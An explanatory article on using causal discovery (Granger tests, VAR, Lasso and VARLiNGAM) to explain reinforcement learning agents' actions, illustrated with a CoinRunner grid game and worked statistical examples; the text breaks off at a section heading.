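# Causal discovery methods for explaining reinforcement learning agents' behaviour

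## What does it mean to explain an agent's action by its causes?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Researchers have applied it to games, robots, self-driving cars and healthcare. The learned behaviour is usually stored in a neural network that people can't read, so an engineer can't inspect the network to find out why the program attacked, braked or did nothing. One option is to record what the program observed and did, then estimate from the recording which quantities influenced which, a method called causal discovery. This produces a diagram of causes, which a second procedure turns into a sentence such as "it attacked because it had picked up the power-up".

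### One game and its log

*Causal Explanations Over Time* (Dhami and Kersting, 2025) uses a small grid game called CoinRunner. The board holds a player, a gold coin, a power-up, an enemy and a goal, mostly in random positions. The player starts with 20 points and loses one every second until it reaches the goal. A coin adds 5 points. Running into the enemy adds 9 points if the player has collected the power-up, and otherwise ends the game with a score of −20.

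In a game, the agent is the system that controls the player. It repeatedly observes its environment and chooses an action. The state is the situation on the board at one moment, and the reward is the points gained or lost after a move. A policy is the rule the agent uses to turn observations into actions. An episode, which some papers call a rollout, is one run from start to end.

*A Bayesian Network Approach to Explainable Reinforcement Learning with Distal Information* (Milani, Moll and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard formal version. At step t the agent receives a state sₜ and chooses an action aₜ, and the environment returns a reward rₜ₊₁ and a new state sₜ₊₁. The policy π(a|s) is the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to learn a policy that maximises, on average, the sum rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for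 less. The new state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

A log records states, actions and rewards in time order. For explanation, it consists of features, which are named quantities such as "the enemy exists" or "distance to the goal". In CoinRunner, most features are yes-or-no. Dhami and Kersting represent the action by the object the player is heading for, so "targeting the enemy" is also a feature.

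Dhami and Kersting wrote their agent's policy by hand and named it Killer. When the power-up and the enemy are both on the board, Killer fetches the power-up, runs into the enemy, and then heads for the goal. With very low probability, it does something else. The policy was not learned through reinforcement learning, which affects how far the results apply to trained agents.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

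A causal graph shows features as nodes, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A structural causal model adds an equation for every node. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write the equation as vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ), where the value of feature i is a function of its direct causes in the model, paᵢ, and of influences from outside the model, uᵢ. For Killer, "targeting the enemy" might have "the enemy exists" and "the power-up exists" one step earlier as its causes, with uᵢ standing for the rare lapses. An intervention sets a feature from outside, which the model represents by replacing that feature's equation with the chosen value and leaving every other equation unchanged.

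Interventions matter because of confounders. A confounder is a common cause of two features, which makes them correlated even if neither affects the other. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a clinic where patients' age, U, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the records omit it. The doctor gives treatment 1 to everyone below 0.8 and treatment 0 to the oldest fifth. A patient recovers if U is below 0.4 − ΔX, where X is the treatment and Δ is a positive number, here 0.1, so treatment 1 is worse.

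In the doctor's records, 37.5% of the patients on treatment 1 recovered and none on treatment 0 did. These rates are good predictions for the doctor's next patient, but they rank the treatments in the wrong order. If a second doctor ignored age and gave everybody treatment 0, 40% would recover, compared with 30% if everybody got treatment 1. The order flips because age influenced both the prescription and the recovery.

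We can also ask whether a particular patient who did not recover on treatment 1 would have recovered on treatment 0. According to the equations, this patient's age is between 0.3 and 0.8, and only patients below 0.4 would have recovered on treatment 0, so the chance is one in five. We generally cannot get this number from the records or from an experiment on new patients, because neither shows what would have happened to this same patient under the other treatment.

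Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish seeing, doing and imagining, usually called association, intervention and counterfactual. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of how people explain things to one another, Miller (2018) places why-questions at the counterfactual level, because answering one means simulating alternative causes to see whether the event still happens. He adds that people usually ask why P happened instead of some Q.

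Not every "why" in this literature meets that standard. Dhami and Kersting state in a footnote that their "why" refers to the wording of the question and is not directly related to counterfactuals. Suppose that in every logged episode of their game, the power-up vanished only because the player had collected it. Then "the power-up is gone" and "the player has the power-up" become true at the same moment, and they predict the player's turn towards the enemy equally well. A programmer could separate them by deleting the power-up mid-game without giving it to the player, and watching where the player went. To test the counterfactual, the programmer would replay one episode with the same positions and chance events, removing only the power-up. Neither test is possible with the log alone. One of the sample answers that Dhami and Kersting print lists both features as reasons for the same move.

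### Three kinds of arrow

Several mechanisms produce an agent's log, and each contributes its own arrows to the causal graph. The policy determines the arrows from state to action, as when Killer heads for an enemy because it is there. The environment determines the arrows from state and action to the next state, as when a collision removes the enemy from the board. The scoring rules determine the arrows from a state or an action to the reward. A new policy changes only the arrows from state to action. If the programmer instead cuts the bonus for the enemy from 9 points to 1, the arrows into the reward change immediately, but a fixed policy behaves as before.

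Bareinboim and colleagues set out the same division for a shop, with one equation for the stock, one for the manager's order and one for the day's profit. An unrecorded operating error affects all three. In the manager's log, when the shelf is empty and the manager orders nothing, the shelf is full the next day with probability 0.1. When somebody else forbids the order, the probability is 0.82. Stocking errors are very common in this shop, and they can fill a shelf. So even the effect of an action on its consequence, which seems easy to estimate, can be estimated wrongly if the log omits something that influenced both.

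"Why did it do that?" may be a question about any of these arrows. Miller reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes "how come?", which is about a cause, from "what for?", which is about a purpose. Physics explains how come planets are round, but only something like a ball bearing, which somebody made round so that it would roll, also has an answer to "what for?". For an agent's action, "how come?" is about the arrows into the action, and "what for?" is about the arrows out of it, towards the reward.

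Dhami and Kersting give both retrospective and anticipative answers. One of their retrospective answers explains why the player targeted the enemy by referring to the previous step: the player was already targeting the enemy, had not yet collided with it and had collected the power-up. The matching anticipative answer lists effects on the next step, including a higher chance of a collision and a lower score. A lower score is an odd aim. It presumably appears because the player loses a point every second whatever it does, and because the answer covers only the next step, which leaves out the 9 points that the collision will bring.

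Other studies cover only one side. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) explain trained agents by how their actions affect the environment and, through it, the reward. They call the underlying graph an action influence model. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) also models the structure of the environment and explains actions by the chains of effects that follow from them. Every arrow in such a graph can be correct even if the graph contains nothing about the policy. In CoinRunner, the environment arrows are the same for Killer and for a second scripted agent that collects coins. Hitting the enemy with the power-up earns either agent 9 points.

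In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) study MicroRTS, a simple real-time strategy game. Their nodes are counts of units, such as the number of enemy barracks or of the player's own ranged fighters, and there is no node for the action. In a hypothetical graph with an arrow from enemy barracks to own ranged fighters, the arrow would combine the agent's decision to build the fighters with the game's rules about what building them requires. Such a graph may be what someone studying strategy wants, but it does not describe the policy alone.

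*A Roadmap Towards Improving Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning With Causal Discovery And Inference* (2025), which aims more at improving agents than at explaining them, treats an agent's actions as interventions on its world. This helps with learning the arrows that leave the action, especially when the agent picks some of its moves at random, but not the arrows that enter it. Learning those by experiment would require changing what the agent observes, and an ordinary log contains no such changes.

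### From the expert's drawing to the data

The first causal explanations of agents relied on a person to draw the graph. Madumal and colleagues took the arrows as given and learned only the equations during the agent's training. They argued, reasonably, that specifying the direction of causes is much easier than learning a full model of the environment, and that the result can be tested against the data. Their graph for the strategy game StarCraft II had nine state variables and four actions, few enough to draw by hand. But in their conclusion they list as a weakness that "the causal model must be given beforehand". *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022), a review, adds that the graph has to be faithful to the problem, and calls the construction of a full causal graph an open problem.

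Later work tried to learn the graph from data instead of relying on an expert. Milani and colleagues adopted the approach of Madumal and colleagues but replaced the hand-drawn graph with one produced by an automatic structure-learning algorithm, to minimise user input. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* also requires no structural knowledge from experts, and Zhang and colleagues estimate their graph from replayed episodes of a trained agent.

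The case for causal discovery is stronger for arrows into the action. An expert on StarCraft knows how the game works but has no special knowledge of what a particular network relies on. The programmer knows which inputs the network receives, but not how much each one affects its choices. A hand-drawn graph of the policy would therefore be a guess about what needs explaining.

Causal discovery can find the links between variables, but people still have to define the variables. The world-model method needs a known division of the environment into variables. Zhang and colleagues take their features from domain experts because, they argue, even methods that find concepts automatically still need people to group, prune and align them. This is a limitation because a cause that nobody named cannot appear in the graph, and if it influences two features that do appear, it is a confounder.

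With differences of detail, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose the features that will stand for the state, the action and the reward.
2. Build the time series, by lining up the value of every feature at one step with the values at later steps. The number of steps between a supposed cause and its effect is the lag. Some studies also cut the log into contexts, parts in which they assume that the agent follows one fixed rule, such as "the power-up is gone and the enemy is still there".
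3. Estimate the causal graph from the series.
4. Phrase the explanation, by picking out the arrows that bear on the question and putting them into words.
5. Check the result against the agent. A common measure is fidelity: how well the explanation, or the model behind it, predicts what the agent does.

Few people have explained agents' actions this way. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described the use of causal inference to explain reinforcement learning as sparse. They, Milani and colleagues, and Madumal and colleagues all worked with trained agents. Dhami and Kersting instead compared three of the standard time-series methods on a hand-written agent, Killer, over 500 episodes at a lag of one step. They describe the output as graphs "that we want to assume as causal for the moment". Because Killer is scripted, its true rule is known, and anyone can check the estimated reasons against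 it. But the rule fits in two sentences and hardly ever varies, so a method that recovers it may not do the same for a neural network.

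## How does a Granger test find causes in an agent's log?

Dhami and Kersting ran three methods on Killer's log, including the Granger test, which comes from economics. A researcher predicts the agent's next action twice, once with the past values of some feature and once without. If including them reliably improves the prediction, the feature Granger-causes the action. The predictions usually come from a vector autoregression (VAR), a linear model that predicts every feature from the past values of all the features.

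### Granger's definition

Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, began with an ideal predictor. Let U stand for all the information in the universe up to the previous time step, and U − Y for the same information without the history of a series Y. Write σ²(X|U) for the variance of the errors that the best possible predictor makes when it forecasts X from U. Then Y causes X if

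σ²(X|U) < σ²(X|U − Y),

that is, if throwing away Y's history makes the forecast of X worse. When X also causes Y, there is feedback. Agents' logs are full of feedback, since the state affects the action and the action changes the state.

Nobody can record all the information in the universe, U, and Granger admitted that this part of his definition was "completely unreal". He replaced U with a chosen set of recorded series, D, and restricted the predictor to weighted sums of their past values. He called this testable version "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set D".

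Because the definition depends on D, adding or removing a column of the log can change which columns count as causes. In one of Granger's examples, a series A drives X one step later, and Y is a noisy reading of A. If the log contains just X and Y, then Y causes X by the definition. If the log also contains A, Y no longer counts as a cause. Similarly, an agent might respond to its exact distance from the enemy while the log contains only a rounded distance. The rounded distance would then Granger-cause the action even though the agent never receives it.

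Granger also excluded series that involve no chance. If X grows by exactly b at every step and Y by exactly c, then the last value of either series predicts X perfectly, so we can't learn whether Y matters by comparing forecast errors. CoinRunner's steadily falling score behaves like this between events, as would any clock in the log. The rest of Killer's log is less predictable, and Dhami and Kersting also added a little noise to the data.

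### When does better prediction mean causation?

Reading a Granger result as a cause takes several further assumptions, and agents' logs can break all of them.

The log must include every confounder because, as Granger warned, an omitted one can make Y appear to cause X. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data*, call this condition causal sufficiency and count it among the assumptions that nobody can test from the data. With an agent, the programmer can at least log every input that the network receives. *Decoding the causal drivers of spatial cellular topology*, a biology paper, recommends treating Granger results as hypotheses to test in the laboratory. This advice is easier to follow with a simulated agent, because the programmer can change one feature and run the game again.

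The process must also be stable, which for a VAR means that the averages and variances of the features do not change over time. A log recorded during training isn't stable because the policy keeps changing. Even after training, episodes begin with an enemy on the board and end without one. Dhami and Kersting therefore cut Killer's log into three contexts: the power-up and the enemy both exist, only the enemy exists, or neither does. But while only the enemy exists, "the enemy exists" is always true, and a column that never varies can't improve any prediction. They also included what they call margin frames, presumably a few frames from just outside each context, which would bring back some variation.

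The log's time steps must be short enough to separate causes from effects. *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (2024) gives the example of a small river basin, where rain reaches the river within hours. In daily data, the rain and the rise in the river have the same date, so yesterday's rain may tell us little about today's river. A test on past values misses this influence because it is now an instantaneous effect, one that takes place within a single recorded time step. Granger showed that coarse sampling can make a delayed influence appear instantaneous. Coarse sampling can also make a one-way influence look like feedback.

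Agents' logs have this problem too, and finer sampling doesn't fix it. In the standard notation, the agent receives sₜ and then chooses aₜ, so the arrow we most want to find, from sₜ to aₜ, lies within one step. A test at a lag of one compares aₜ with sₜ₋₁ instead. It can still detect a link, because the board usually changes little between steps, but it will be least accurate when the board has just changed.

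Moving each action down one row puts the observation and the response one step apart. However, the action then shares a row with the state it produced, so the test misses the action's effect on that state. A better solution is to fit the action's equation separately and include sₜ among its predictors. The agent observes before it acts, so the order within the step is known without a lag to establish it. Dhami and Kersting excluded instantaneous effects for all three of their methods.

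### Building the table

Before fitting anything, the researcher turns the log into a table with one row per time step. Each row holds the value to predict and, beside it, the values of every feature at the previous step. Here is an invented example for two short episodes of CoinRunner, where 1 means yes and 0 means no:

| Episode | Step t | Enemy exists, t−1 | Has power-up, t−1 | Heading for enemy, t−1 | Heading for enemy, t |
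|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Neither episode has a row for step 1, because nothing came before it. In general, with a maximum lag of p, an episode of T steps gives T − p usable rows. If the researcher joined the episodes into one series, the start of episode 2 would follow the end of episode 1. The table would contain a row in which a dead enemy comes back to life, and the researcher would be fitting the regression to an event that didn't happen in the game.

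Standard VAR software requires one unbroken series, so there are two ways to handle many episodes. The researcher can stack the rows as above and fit one regression to them all, which assumes the same coefficients hold in every episode. Dhami and Kersting instead fitted a separate graph to each of their 500 episodes and averaged the graphs for each context. This avoids rows that span two episodes but leaves little data for each fit. In one of their examples, the player heads for the enemy only from action 23 to action 28.

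A yes-or-no feature becomes a column of ones and zeros. If the agent chooses between up, down, left and right, numbering the moves 1 to 4 would make the regression treat "right" as four times "up". The usual solution is a separate yes-or-no column for each move, with one left out because the four always add up to 1, so any three determine the fourth. Dhami and Kersting coded the player's target similarly, using cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two directions agree, so that the player could target only one object at a time.

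The researcher also has to choose the maximum lag. The model misses causes that take longer than this lag to act, but a lag that is too long gives the model too many coefficients for the data. With 15 features, each equation has 16 coefficients at a lag of one and 76 at a lag of five. Researchers commonly fit the model at several lags and keep the one with the best score on an information criterion, which measures how closely the model fits the data and subtracts a penalty for every coefficient.

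### The VAR equation

At a lag of one, the model is

xₜ = c + M₁xₜ₋₁ + eₜ.

Here xₜ is the list of all features at step t, c is a list of constants, and eₜ is the list of prediction errors. M₁ is a square table of weights. The weight in row i and column j is how much the prediction of feature i changes when feature j is one unit higher at the previous step and the other features stay the same. For longer lags, the researcher adds M₂xₜ₋₂, M₃xₜ₋₃ and so on.

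Each row of M₁ is an ordinary regression. With the features in the table above, the equation for the action is

Hₜ = c + m₁Eₜ₋₁ + m₂Pₜ₋₁ + m₃Hₜ₋₁ + eₜ,

where H is heading for the enemy, E is the enemy's existence and P is having the power-up. Least squares chooses the c, m₁, m₂ and m₃ that make the sum of the squared errors over all rows as small as possible. If Z is the table of predictors with a column of ones added for the constant, and y is the column to predict, the solution is (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀy. It exists only if no column of Z is an exact combination of the others.

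The weight m₃, on the agent's own last action, is easy to misread. A policy of the form π(a|s) depends only on the current state, so the last action can matter only through its effect on that state. If m₃ is large, the other columns probably leave out part of what the agent sees, such as the positions of the objects, and the last action stands in for it. "It was already heading for the enemy" may therefore explain very little about why the agent acted as it did, even if it predicts the action very well.

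### The F-test

To test whether P Granger-causes H, the researcher fits the equation for H with P and again without it. The fit with P can never be worse, since even a column of random numbers reduces the squared errors slightly. The question is whether the improvement is larger than a useless column would typically bring. *Granger causality test for heteroskedastic and structural-break time series* (2023) describes the standard answer, an F-test that compares the two regressions:

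F = [(RSS₀ − RSS₁) / q] / [RSS₁ / (n − k)].

RSS₀ is the sum of squared errors without the candidate cause, and RSS₁ is the sum with it. Here q is the number of added terms, n is the number of rows, and k is the number of coefficients in the larger regression. If the candidate doesn't help predict the outcome, F is usually around 1.

Take some made-up figures. A table has 200 rows, and the smaller regression predicts the action from a constant and the action's own last value. Its squared errors add up to 50. Adding the candidate brings the sum down to 46, and the larger regression has three coefficients. So

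F = (4 / 1) / (46 / 197) ≈ 17.1.

With 1 and 197 degrees of freedom, a useless candidate would give an F above 3.9 only 5% of the time. It would give an F of at least 17.1 about once in 20,000 tests, so the p-value is about 0.00005 and this candidate passes easily.

The p-value doesn't measure how much the candidate matters. In this example, the squared errors would sum to 50 over 200 rows if the agent took the action half the time and its last action didn't help predict the next. If the candidate is also true half the time, a drop to 46 means that the agent takes the action in about 64% of cases when the candidate is true and 36% when it is false. Suppose instead that the table has 20,000 rows and the sum falls from 5,000 to 4,999. F is about 4.0 and the p-value about 0.046, so the candidate still passes at the usual threshold of 0.05, even though the two rates are now about 50.7% and 49.3%.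 Simulated agents can produce millions of rows, enough for almost any feature with slight predictive value to pass.

It therefore helps to report the size of the effect as well. *Estimation of Granger causality through Artificial Neural Networks* uses the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances, which is roughly 0.083 for the small table and 0.0002 for the large one. Dhami and Kersting ran the test at the 0.05 threshold and used the VAR coefficient as the weight of each arrow that passed. Their coefficient from targeting the enemy to colliding with it is only 0.04, even though Killer almost never hits an enemy it wasn't heading for. Presumably the coefficient is small because Killer usually needs several steps to reach the enemy, and only the last one ends in a collision.

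The p-value is reliable only if the test's assumptions hold. *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) warns that the F-test suits only observations that are independent from one step to the next, which consecutive steps of a game are not. If the model's lags don't capture this dependence, errors in neighbouring rows resemble one another. Then 200 rows may carry only as much information as 50 independent ones, and the p-value is usually too small.

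A stricter check is to forecast new data. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980), who studied whether advertising drives consumption or the reverse, argued that the best evidence comes from forecasts of data not used for fitting. For an agent, this means fitting both regressions on some episodes and comparing their errors on others. A feature that improved the fit by luck will usually fail to improve the forecast.

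### One candidate or all of them

In a pairwise test, the regressions contain only the action and one candidate cause. *Inferring causation from time series in Earth system sciences* explains that a two-variable model doesn't account for indirect links or common drivers, so the test can report false causes. For example, picking up the power-up makes Killer head for the enemy, which leads to a collision, so a pairwise test may report that the power-up causes the collision directly. A conditional test includes the other features in both regressions, so the power-up has to improve the prediction beyond what "heading for the enemy" already gives.

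Conditional tests can miss a cause when two columns carry the same information. In CoinRunner, the player turns yellow when it collects the power-up. If the log has one column for the colour and another for the power-up, dropping either one doesn't make the prediction worse, because the other holds the same information. Both tests come out negative, although the agent may depend entirely on what the two columns have in common. A little separate noise in each column can reverse the result. Both tests can then come out positive, because the average of two noisy readings of the same quantity is more accurate than either reading alone.

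Running many tests produces false positives. A log with 15 features has 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs, so even if no feature affects another, about ten tests will pass at the 0.05 threshold. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.00024. The candidate in the table of 200 rows would still pass, but the one in the table of 20,000 would not. Averaging over 500 episodes, as Dhami and Kersting did, also weakens arrows that arise by chance, because their signs tend to vary between episodes. It doesn't weaken a false arrow produced by a missing common cause, because that arrow is the same in every episode.

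### Yes-or-no actions

A linear VAR treats a yes-or-no action as if it were a quantity, and we can read its prediction as a probability. The arithmetic goes wrong when causes work in combination. Say that an agent attacks only if there is an enemy and it has the power-up, and that all four combinations are equally common in the log. Least squares then gives

predicted attack = −0.25 + 0.5 × enemy + 0.5 × power-up.

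When an enemy and a power-up are both present, the regression predicts an attack probability of 0.75, although the agent always attacks. When neither is present, it predicts −0.25, which isn't a valid probability. The regression still finds both causes, but it treats each as adding 0.5 to the probability of an attack, when the agent attacks only if both are present. The weights also depend on which situations the log contains. If every row has an enemy, the power-up gets a weight of 1 and the enemy gets none, although the agent's rule is the same. The typical size of the error also changes with the prediction, which violates another assumption of the F-test.

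Logistic regression keeps the predictions between 0 and 1. It models the logarithm of the odds, log[p/(1 − p)], as a weighted sum of the features, where p is the probability of the action. The researcher again fits the model with and without the candidate, but compares how probable each model makes the recorded actions. The test statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood, instead of F. Multinomial logistic regression handles more than two actions. If some feature predicts the action without exception, as can happen with a very consistent agent, the best-fitting weight is infinite and the usual p-value is meaningless.

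Transfer entropy removes the weighted sum altogether. Entropy, H, measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The transfer entropy from X to Y is

H(Yₜ | past of Y) − H(Yₜ | past of Y and past of X),

the uncertainty about Y that X's past removes. If an agent attacks half the time and its own past gives no clue, we start with one bit. If it attacks 90% of the time with the power-up and 10% of the time without, 0.47 bits remain when we know about the power-up, so the transfer entropy is 0.53 bits. For variables with a joint normal distribution, transfer entropy and Granger causality are equivalent.

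The two methods give different results when the agent follows a rule such as "attack if exactly one of two switches is on". If the four settings are equally common, a linear regression gives both switches a weight of zero. Transfer entropy from one switch is one bit when the other switch's past is included in both terms. It needs more data because, without a formula linking the combinations of past values, each one needs its own estimate, and ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations.

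Pina, De Silva and Artaud, in *Learning Independently from Causality in Multi-Agent Environments*, wrote this definition out for reinforcement learning. They treat an episode as a time series and define the transfer entropy from an agent's observations to the team's reward. They wanted to improve training. In a simulated warehouse, four agents had to carry boxes in pairs, and some learned to stand idle and collect the shared reward. To prevent this, Pina and colleagues gave an agent the reward only if it had helped to cause it. But in the experiments they used a hand-written rule to decide which agents had helped. An agent counted if the reward was positive and it was carrying a box at that step or the one before. The team earned far more with this rule than without it, which is evidence that the rule works but doesn't show whether transfer entropy could have found the same causes from the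 log.

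## What do Lasso and VARLiNGAM do differently?

The other two methods Dhami and Kersting ran on Killer's log, Lasso and VARLiNGAM, start from the same linear equations as the Granger test. Lasso replaces the separate tests with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, so a single regression both selects the causes and estimates their effects. VARLiNGAM adds effects within a single time step and infers their direction from the shape of the noise distribution.

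### The Lasso penalty

Let y be the column to predict, such as the agent's next action. Let X be the table of past feature values, with n rows, and b the list of coefficients. Where least squares minimises only the squared errors, Lasso minimises

(1/2n)‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖₁.

The first term is half the average squared error. In the second, ‖b‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and λ is the penalty per unit of that sum. When λ = 0, Lasso gives the least-squares solution, and when λ is large enough, every coefficient is zero.

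When the features are uncorrelated and standardised (rescaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1), Lasso chooses each coefficient b separately to minimise ½(b − b̂)² + λ|b|, where b̂ is the least-squares coefficient. This moves b̂ towards zero by λ, stopping if it reaches zero. At λ = 0.1, a coefficient of 0.40 becomes 0.30. A coefficient of 0.05 becomes 0, because raising b slightly above zero reduces the first term at a rate of 0.05 but increases the penalty at a rate of 0.1.

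Lasso penalizes the absolute values of the coefficients, which can make some of them exactly zero. *High-Dimensional Graphs and Variable Selection with the Lasso* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2006) explains that a penalty on squared coefficients would shrink them without making any exactly zero. A penalty that used a power below 1 would produce zeros, but the problem would no longer be convex, so a computer could settle on a solution that isn't the best one.

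A reported λ is hard to interpret without its formula. Meinshausen and Bühlmann divide the squared errors by n instead of 2n, and other papers don't divide them at all. With 200 rows, the same penalty corresponds to λ = 0.1 in the formula above, 0.2 in theirs and 40 in the undivided version.

The penalty also makes Lasso more likely to drop rare causes. Suppose an alarm sounds in 1% of the rows, and the agent always stops when it sounds and stops half the time otherwise. If the alarm is unrelated to the other features, its coefficient after standardising both columns is just under 0.1. Lasso at λ = 0.1 therefore removes it, even though an F-test on 10,000 independent rows would give an F of about 100. This is a serious weakness for explaining what an agent does in emergencies, which are usually rare.

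### Choosing the penalty

Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, ten parts, fit Lasso to nine of them at many values of λ, and measure the prediction error on the tenth. They repeat this with each part left out in turn and keep the λ with the lowest average error. When the data come from an agent's log, each episode should stay in one part, because otherwise the left-out rows will have near-copies among the rows used for fitting.

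Cross-validation estimates the best λ for prediction, which tends to keep false causes because a λ large enough to remove them would shrink the real coefficients too far. For example, suppose that the coefficient of 0.40 is correct and that the 0.05 arose by chance, so its true value is 0. With uncorrelated standardised features, the extra squared error on new data is the sum of the squared mistakes in the coefficients. The smallest λ that removes the false cause is 0.05, which also reduces the real coefficient to 0.35, so the extra error is 0.05² = 0.0025. A λ of 0.025 gives coefficients of 0.375 and 0.025, which keeps the false cause but halves the extra error to 2 × 0.025² = 0.00125.

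Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved a general version of this for independent observations from a normal distribution. In their example, only two variables are related to each other. When Lasso predicts one of these two with the prediction-optimal λ, the probability that it selects the wrong set of variables approaches 1 as the data and the number of variables grow. They also showed that a larger λ can select the right set.

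*Discovering Graphical Granger Causality Using the Truncating Lasso Penalty* (Shojaie and Michailidis, 2010) gives a formula for setting a larger λ to limit false arrows directly. The formula depends on the number of rows, features and lags and on an error rate chosen in advance. For 1,000 independent rows, 15 features, a lag of one and an error rate of 5%, it gives a λ of about 0.12 on the scale used here. Another option is the adaptive Lasso, which runs Lasso once and then again with a larger penalty on the coefficients that came out small. This removes weak candidates while shrinking strong ones less.

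### Correlated features

If CoinRunner's log has identical columns for the player's colour and the power-up, conditional Granger tests will show no effect for either. Lasso would give their joint effect a non-zero weight, but ‖b‖₁ is the same whether that weight goes to the colour, the power-up or both. The software returns one of these solutions, and the choice may depend on the order of the columns. If the columns differ slightly, Lasso usually selects whichever happens to fit the sample better. Refitting it on different sets of episodes will often reveal the problem, because the selected feature will change.

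Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when enough data solves such problems. Take a false feature and predict it from the true causes by least squares. Add up the resulting coefficients, giving each a plus if that cause has a positive effect on the outcome and a minus if its effect is negative. The total must lie between −1 and 1 for every false feature. They call this the Irrepresentable Condition, and in formal terms it is

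|C₂₁C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| < 1.

C₁₁ contains the correlations among the true causes, C₂₁ contains those between the false features and the true causes, and β₁ contains the true effects. Apart from a technical detail at the boundary, Lasso can find the right causes with near certainty in large samples if and only if this condition holds.

They demonstrate a failure with 1,000 rows and three features. The outcome is 2x₁ + 3x₂ plus noise, and the third feature, which has no effect, is

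x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓e,

where e is separate noise. The total for x₃ is 4/3, so the condition fails. Lasso selects x₃ before either true cause and never removes it as λ falls. The reason is the price. A small amount of x₃ can replace two-thirds as much of x₁ and two-thirds as much of x₂, which saves 4/3 in penalty for every 1 it costs. It makes the fit slightly worse, but for a small enough amount the saving is always larger. If the effect of x₁ is −2 instead, the total is −⅔ + ⅔ = 0, and Lasso can find the right pair.

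Agents' logs can easily contain a column like x₃. An example is a "threat level" that a programmer calculated from the enemy's distance and the player's health. Lasso may select the threat level even if the agent uses the distance and the health directly.

With only two features, the condition holds unless they are perfectly correlated, so the problem with near-duplicates is too little data. With more features, the condition often fails. Zhao and Yu generated 1,000 random correlation matrices for each of several sizes. With 16 features, the condition held in 93.7% of them when two features were true causes, 44.9% when four were, and 8.9% when eight were. A researcher can't check the condition on a real log without knowing the true causes, but it is sure to hold if every correlation between features is smaller than 1/(2q − 1) in absolute value, where q is the number of true causes. For three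 causes the limit is 0.2, which is strict for features that describe the same small board.

### From regressions to a graph

To build a Granger graph with Lasso, the researcher regresses each feature on the past values of all the features and draws an arrow for every non-zero coefficient. With 15 features, this takes 15 regressions instead of 210 tests, and it works even if there are more coefficients than rows of data.

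Arnold, Liu and Abe (2007) compared several algorithms of this type, which they called graphical Granger methods. According to Shojaie and Michailidis, Arnold and colleagues applied Lasso to performance indicators used to analyse stock prices. Dhami and Kersting cite both papers for Lasso and describe it as a method for data with many variables and few examples. Their own data fit that description well, since they estimated a separate graph for each short episode.

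Plain Lasso may select the same feature at lags one, three and four, which is hard to interpret. An earlier solution, the group Lasso, keeps or removes all the lags of a feature together, but Shojaie and Michailidis object that it loses the delay and can't reliably give the sign of the effect. They needed the sign to know which genes switch others on or off. Explaining an agent's behaviour also requires it, since only the sign distinguishes "because the enemy was near" from "although the enemy was near".

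The truncating Lasso assumes that the graph has fewer arrows at longer lags. It estimates the effects one lag at a time, and once a lag has too few arrows, it penalizes all longer lags so heavily that their effects become zero. In simulations with 100 variables and 50 independent series, the version that combined truncation with adaptive weights came closest to the true graph, though its advantage shrank in large samples. On nine human genes with a known network, it did slightly better than the group Lasso, but an algorithm that searches over whole graphs beat both.

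The assumption that influence fades over time seems reasonable for arrows into an action, because a policy of the form π(a|s) uses only the current state. It is less reasonable for the environment. If a building in a strategy game takes 50 steps to finish, the graph has an arrow at lag 50 and perhaps none between lag 2 and lag 49, so the truncating Lasso would probably stop before reaching lag 50.

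### VARLiNGAM and effects within a step

All these versions of Lasso, like the Granger test, use only past values. VARLiNGAM also includes instantaneous effects. Hyvärinen, Zhang and colleagues (2010), in *Estimation of a Structural Vector Autoregression Model Using Non-Gaussianity*, write the model, for a lag of one, as

xₜ = B₀xₜ + B₁xₜ₋₁ + eₜ.

In VARLiNGAM's model, B₀ holds the instantaneous effects, B₁ the effects of the previous step, and eₜ the noise. VARLiNGAM assumes that the noise terms are independent of one another and over time, that they are not Gaussian, that the arrows within a step form no loops, and that the log contains every confounder.

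We can't estimate B₀ by regressing each feature on all the others in the same row, because a regression finds a relationship in both directions. Hyvärinen and colleagues therefore work in stages:

1. Fit an ordinary VAR by least squares, which gives the table of weights M₁.
2. Subtract its predictions from the data. The residuals are the part of each feature that the past doesn't predict.
3. Run LiNGAM, short for linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, on the residuals. This gives B₀.
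4. Calculate B₁ = (I − B₀)M₁, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The last step follows from the model. Moving B₀xₜ to the left side gives (I − B₀)xₜ = B₁xₜ₋₁ + eₜ, so xₜ = (I − B₀)⁻¹B₁xₜ₋₁ + (I − B₀)⁻¹eₜ. The VAR estimates the weights on xₜ₋₁, so M₁ = (I − B₀)⁻¹B₁. If there are any instantaneous effects, some of the VAR's weights mix them with delayed effects.

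### Why the noise reveals the direction

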